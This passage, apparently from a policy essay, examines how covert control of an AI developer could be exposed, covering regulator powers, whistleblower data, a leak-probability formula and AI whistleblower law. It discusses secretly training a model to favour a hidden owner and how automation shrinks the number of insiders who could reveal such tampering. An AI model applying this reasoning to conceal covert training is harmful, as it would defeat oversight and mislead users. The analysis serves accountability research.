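Most evaluators have access because AI developers chose to grant it, and developers can refuse. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute for testing.

A House of Commons committee then asked for the evidence behind METR's November report. On December 4, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted version, citing commercial sensitivity. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

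The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. This seems right in principle, since Anthropic had already shown the material to METR. But every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a parliamentary committee leaks more easily than a small research team. A Commons committee can formally demand documents, but it can do little to a foreign company that refuses.

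American agencies have stronger powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency was seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

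If a company ignores such a demand, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it. A witness who lies under oath commits a crime. The agency doesn't have to accept the company's choice of documents or staff, and no contract lets the company redact what investigators read. The FTC's earlier study of cloud partnerships shows that it can obtain confidential contracts.

But the FTC is investigating whether the companies deceived or harmed consumers, not who gives them orders. An investigation of Fernhill could lead to Keel if Fernhill had advertised its model as impartial while training it to favour his businesses. The investigators would first have to suspect this, because they get only what they know to ask for. METR's staff work inside a developer, so they can follow up something odd they notice. They also understand training data much better than most lawyers.

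A legislature could give qualified evaluators a legal right of access and require them to send evidence of hidden control to a regulator immediately. The developer could then no longer refuse access or receive advance notice. It could still dispute which passages the public may read, and a court could read them and decide.

Compulsory powers also belong to a government, which may not want to find out who controls a developer. The president nominates the FTC's commissioners, so if American officials had secretly told Fernhill how its model should answer political questions, the FTC would be unlikely to expose them. A secrecy order could also stop METR from publishing anything it found.

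## Insiders, and how long a secret lasts

An engineer at Fernhill who was told to add strange training data, or an assistant who books Vera's meetings with Keel, may already know what an auditor would spend months looking for. Whether outsiders ever hear about it depends on how many such insiders there are and what happens to those who talk.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The three economists behind the Arthur Andersen study had earlier looked at who brings fraud to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The figures changed somewhat in the 2009 manuscript of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which became the published article:

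| Who exposed the fraud | 2007 version | 2009 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| Journalists | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6% | 7% |

The later version also credits short sellers with 14.5% of cases. It counts a case as theirs if bets against the company had risen sharply beforehand, which may explain why some other groups' percentages fell.

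Dyck and colleagues searched news coverage of each case, finding about 800 articles on each, and credited whoever started the process of exposing it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. The later percentages cover 152 of the 216 cases. In the rest, the company disclosed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis.

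Employees come first in both versions even though nobody pays them to look for fraud. They learn about it while doing their jobs, whereas a short seller has to search through accounts. Their role may also be larger than either version shows, since some of the newspaper stories could have begun with a secret tip from an employee.

Several of the other groups would be less useful at an AI developer. No regulator inspects Fernhill the way a bank examiner inspects a bank, and short sellers can't bet against it until it lists its shares. Journalists might be more useful than usual, because their share rises to 24% when larger frauds count for more, and a secret owner of a leading AI company would be a huge story.

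These figures cover only detected frauds, perhaps a third of the total. Employees would also help less in exposing Keel's nominees than in exposing fraud, since nobody at Fernhill has to know about the nominees.

### What talking costs, and what it can pay

Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many others who exposed a fraud stayed anonymous (the 2009 manuscript gives both 37% and 45%). These figures cover only employees who decided that talking was worth it, so those who kept quiet may have expected worse.

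Auditors had little reason to speak up either. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

Money does seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who reveals that a company has defrauded the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% elsewhere. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. Healthcare also didn't have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits. In the three cases that had paid out, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

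By contrast, the study found no sign that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. The data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that protection alone would bring many people forward.

The False Claims Act could already apply to some kinds of hidden control. Suppose Fernhill promises the tax office an impartial model, secretly trains it to favour Keel's companies, and later has to repay $100 million. The engineer who reported this would get at least $15 million. If she thought she had a 20% chance of winning, her expected reward would be at least $3 million.

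She might be giving up almost as much. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The engineer's lawsuit could also take five or ten years, and she might never work in the industry again.

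### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) derived a formula for how the risk of exposure grows with the number of people who share a secret. Grimes wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the formula applies to any secret.

Suppose N people know, and each has a probability p of leaking in any given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is:

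φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks arrive at random, like calls to a switchboard. The chance of no leak in t years is e^(−tφ), so the chance that the secret has come out is:

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Take 3,000 people and p = 0.000245, or about one leak per 4,000 people per year. The chance that nobody leaks in a year is 0.48, so φ is 0.52. Over five years, tφ is 2.6 and e^(−2.6) is about 0.07, which gives a 93% chance of exposure. These are the results for five years with the highest and lowest of Grimes's estimates of p:

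| People who know | p = 0.000245 | p = 0.00000409 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 93% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.04% |

Whichever estimate is right, a secret is far safer with 20 people than with 3,000. If AI did the work of staff, fewer people could refuse a hidden controller's orders, as Davidson and his co-authors argue, and fewer could tell anyone about them.

How long a secret lasts depends on how many people know it, not on how many work at the company. Replacing staff with AI would make it much easier to hide changes to the model's training, which might otherwise involve dozens of engineers, but would make almost no difference to secret ownership, because so few people need to know about it anyway.

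### When the number of people changes

A company that is automating its work won't have the same number of insiders every year. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, gives a more general version of the formula, in which N can vary over time:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

The integral adds up the risk from each moment. If N changes only once a year, it is the sum of the yearly values of φ.

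Suppose Vera begins secretly altering Fernhill's model while 3,000 people have to know about it. As AI takes over the work, the number falls to 1,500 in the second year, then 500, 100 and 20. With the higher value of p, the yearly values of φ are about 0.52, 0.31, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.005. They add up to 0.97, so the chance of exposure within five years is 62%, with most of the risk in the first two years.

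That calculation understates Vera's risk of exposure, because people who leave Fernhill remember what they saw. If all 3,000 remember, N never falls and the chance is 93% again. Former staff may also be readier to talk. In the fraud study, 29% of the named whistleblowers had sued over wrongful dismissal, though it's unclear how many of them spoke up because they had lost their jobs, rather than losing their jobs for speaking up. Grimes also expected that removing conspirators quickly would cause panic and make the rest more likely to leak.

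Vera would run a much lower risk of exposure if she waited. If she automates the work first and starts altering the model only once just 20 people need to know, her risk over the next five years is 2.4%. A developer that couldn't keep such a secret with its present staff might be able to keep one in a few years.

### Why the percentages are unreliable

The formula is better for comparing secrets than for predicting when any one of them will come out. Its main weakness is p, which Grimes estimated from three scandals by assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came to light:

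| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The NSA's internet surveillance programme PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The highest estimate is sixty times the lowest. The NSA and FBI secrets both lasted six years, so their estimates differ only because Grimes assumed different numbers of people knew. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's whole staff of 30,000. If only 500 of them knew, the NSA's p would be the same as the FBI's.

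The FBI's figure could be wrong too, because it covers the whole forensic staff, and only 28 agents specialised in the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only those agents knew, p would be about 0.0044, and a secret shared by 20 people would have a 34% chance of coming out within five years, rather than 2.4%.

Grimes overestimated N on purpose, which lowers p, to show that huge conspiracies fail even under assumptions that favour the conspirators. But anyone who uses the same low p to judge small secrets will probably make them look safer than they are. His estimate also has an opposite bias, because all three secrets he used came out, and secrets that never do would suggest a lower p. Grimes acknowledges this second bias but thinks his other assumptions outweigh it. That may be right for a conspiracy as large as a faked moon landing, but it's much less clear for a secret kept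 by a few well-paid people with an offshore lawyer.

The formula also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as the prosecutors who helped expose BCCI. Including it would raise every figure in the table of results.

Another assumption, that one leak is enough to expose a secret, has the opposite effect. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored them. Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss police the truth in 1977, but the secret lasted until 2020. To expose a secret, an insider needs proof and someone willing to act on it.

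A smaller problem is that φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, which caps the chance of exposure in one year at 1 − 1/e, or 63%, even if a million people know. Treating each person's years separately gives L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), which has no such cap. This raises the 93% in the example to about 97% and hardly changes the other three results. For the moon landings, with 411,000 people involved, Grimes calculates that the chance of exposure would reach 95% after 3.7 years. Without the cap it would take 1.8 years, so the correction helps his argument.

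Finally, real people don't decide independently. If Fernhill fires the first engineer who talks, the others will be more hesitant to talk, which lowers p.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but the company didn't give details. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

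Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

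Later that month, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. The company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

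Someone leaking secrets would use disappearing messages, but so would someone who values privacy, and the messages that could show which it was may no longer exist. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a person can break a rule about sensitive information out of concern for safety. The recording device in OpenAI's conference room showed that the company does have secrets worth protecting.

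Whoever is right, other employees know that three colleagues who talked to outsiders lost their jobs, and they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. A vague rule can silence more people than a strict one, because cautious staff will avoid anything that might break it. This is a problem for the outside assessors who began working at OpenAI the following month, because they need employees to speak freely.

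Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on October 29, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence. They wanted answers by November 13.

Their letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, insiders spotted the problem long before any outsider did, and telling executives wasn't enough to fix it.

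Leaving can be more effective. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly and warned that AI threatens human existence, and the resignation spread widely online (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic's chief executive then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The researcher was giving an opinion, which doesn't require secret documents. But an engineer who resigned from Fernhill and accused Vera of working for Keel would need evidence, and taking it with her could get her sued.

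### What protection the law offers

The United States has no general whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to protect AI workers, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but not private employees. Laws for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only people who report a violation of the law, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal.

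It can also be hard to prove why a company fired someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers, but the protections are narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of SB 53 or a danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A Fernhill accountant who noticed Keel's payments to Vera wouldn't qualify. She might have to rely on an older California law that protects employees who report suspected crimes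 and other violations to the government.

Large developers in California must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. That helps if a middle manager is hiding something from Vera, but it's much less useful if Vera is keeping the secret.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from his office, says that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the federal government. The bill would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers, so they wouldn't have to show that anyone had broken a law. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

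The bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, this time covering contractors too, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, so Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two separate AI safety bills in September.

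Grassley's bill may not have helped the three OpenAI researchers. His office says it protects people who go to the federal government, but the researchers' dispute with OpenAI is about conversations with METR and an outside researcher. A law meant to make outside audits work would have to protect employees for what they tell the auditors.

How well the law protects someone who discovers Keel depends on what she finds. If Fernhill's shares trade on a stock exchange, Keel breaks securities rules by not reporting his 60 votes. An employee who reports this has job protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the Securities and Exchange Commission may pay her 10% to 30% of the penalties if they exceed $1 million. An engineer who finds that the model secretly favours Keel's companies has a weaker position, because she may not be able to name a law that Fernhill has broken. If Keel worked for a foreign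 government, she could argue under Grassley's bill that there was a danger to national security. If he were just a businessman who wanted banks to get advice that suited him, she would find it much harder to show that the public was in danger.
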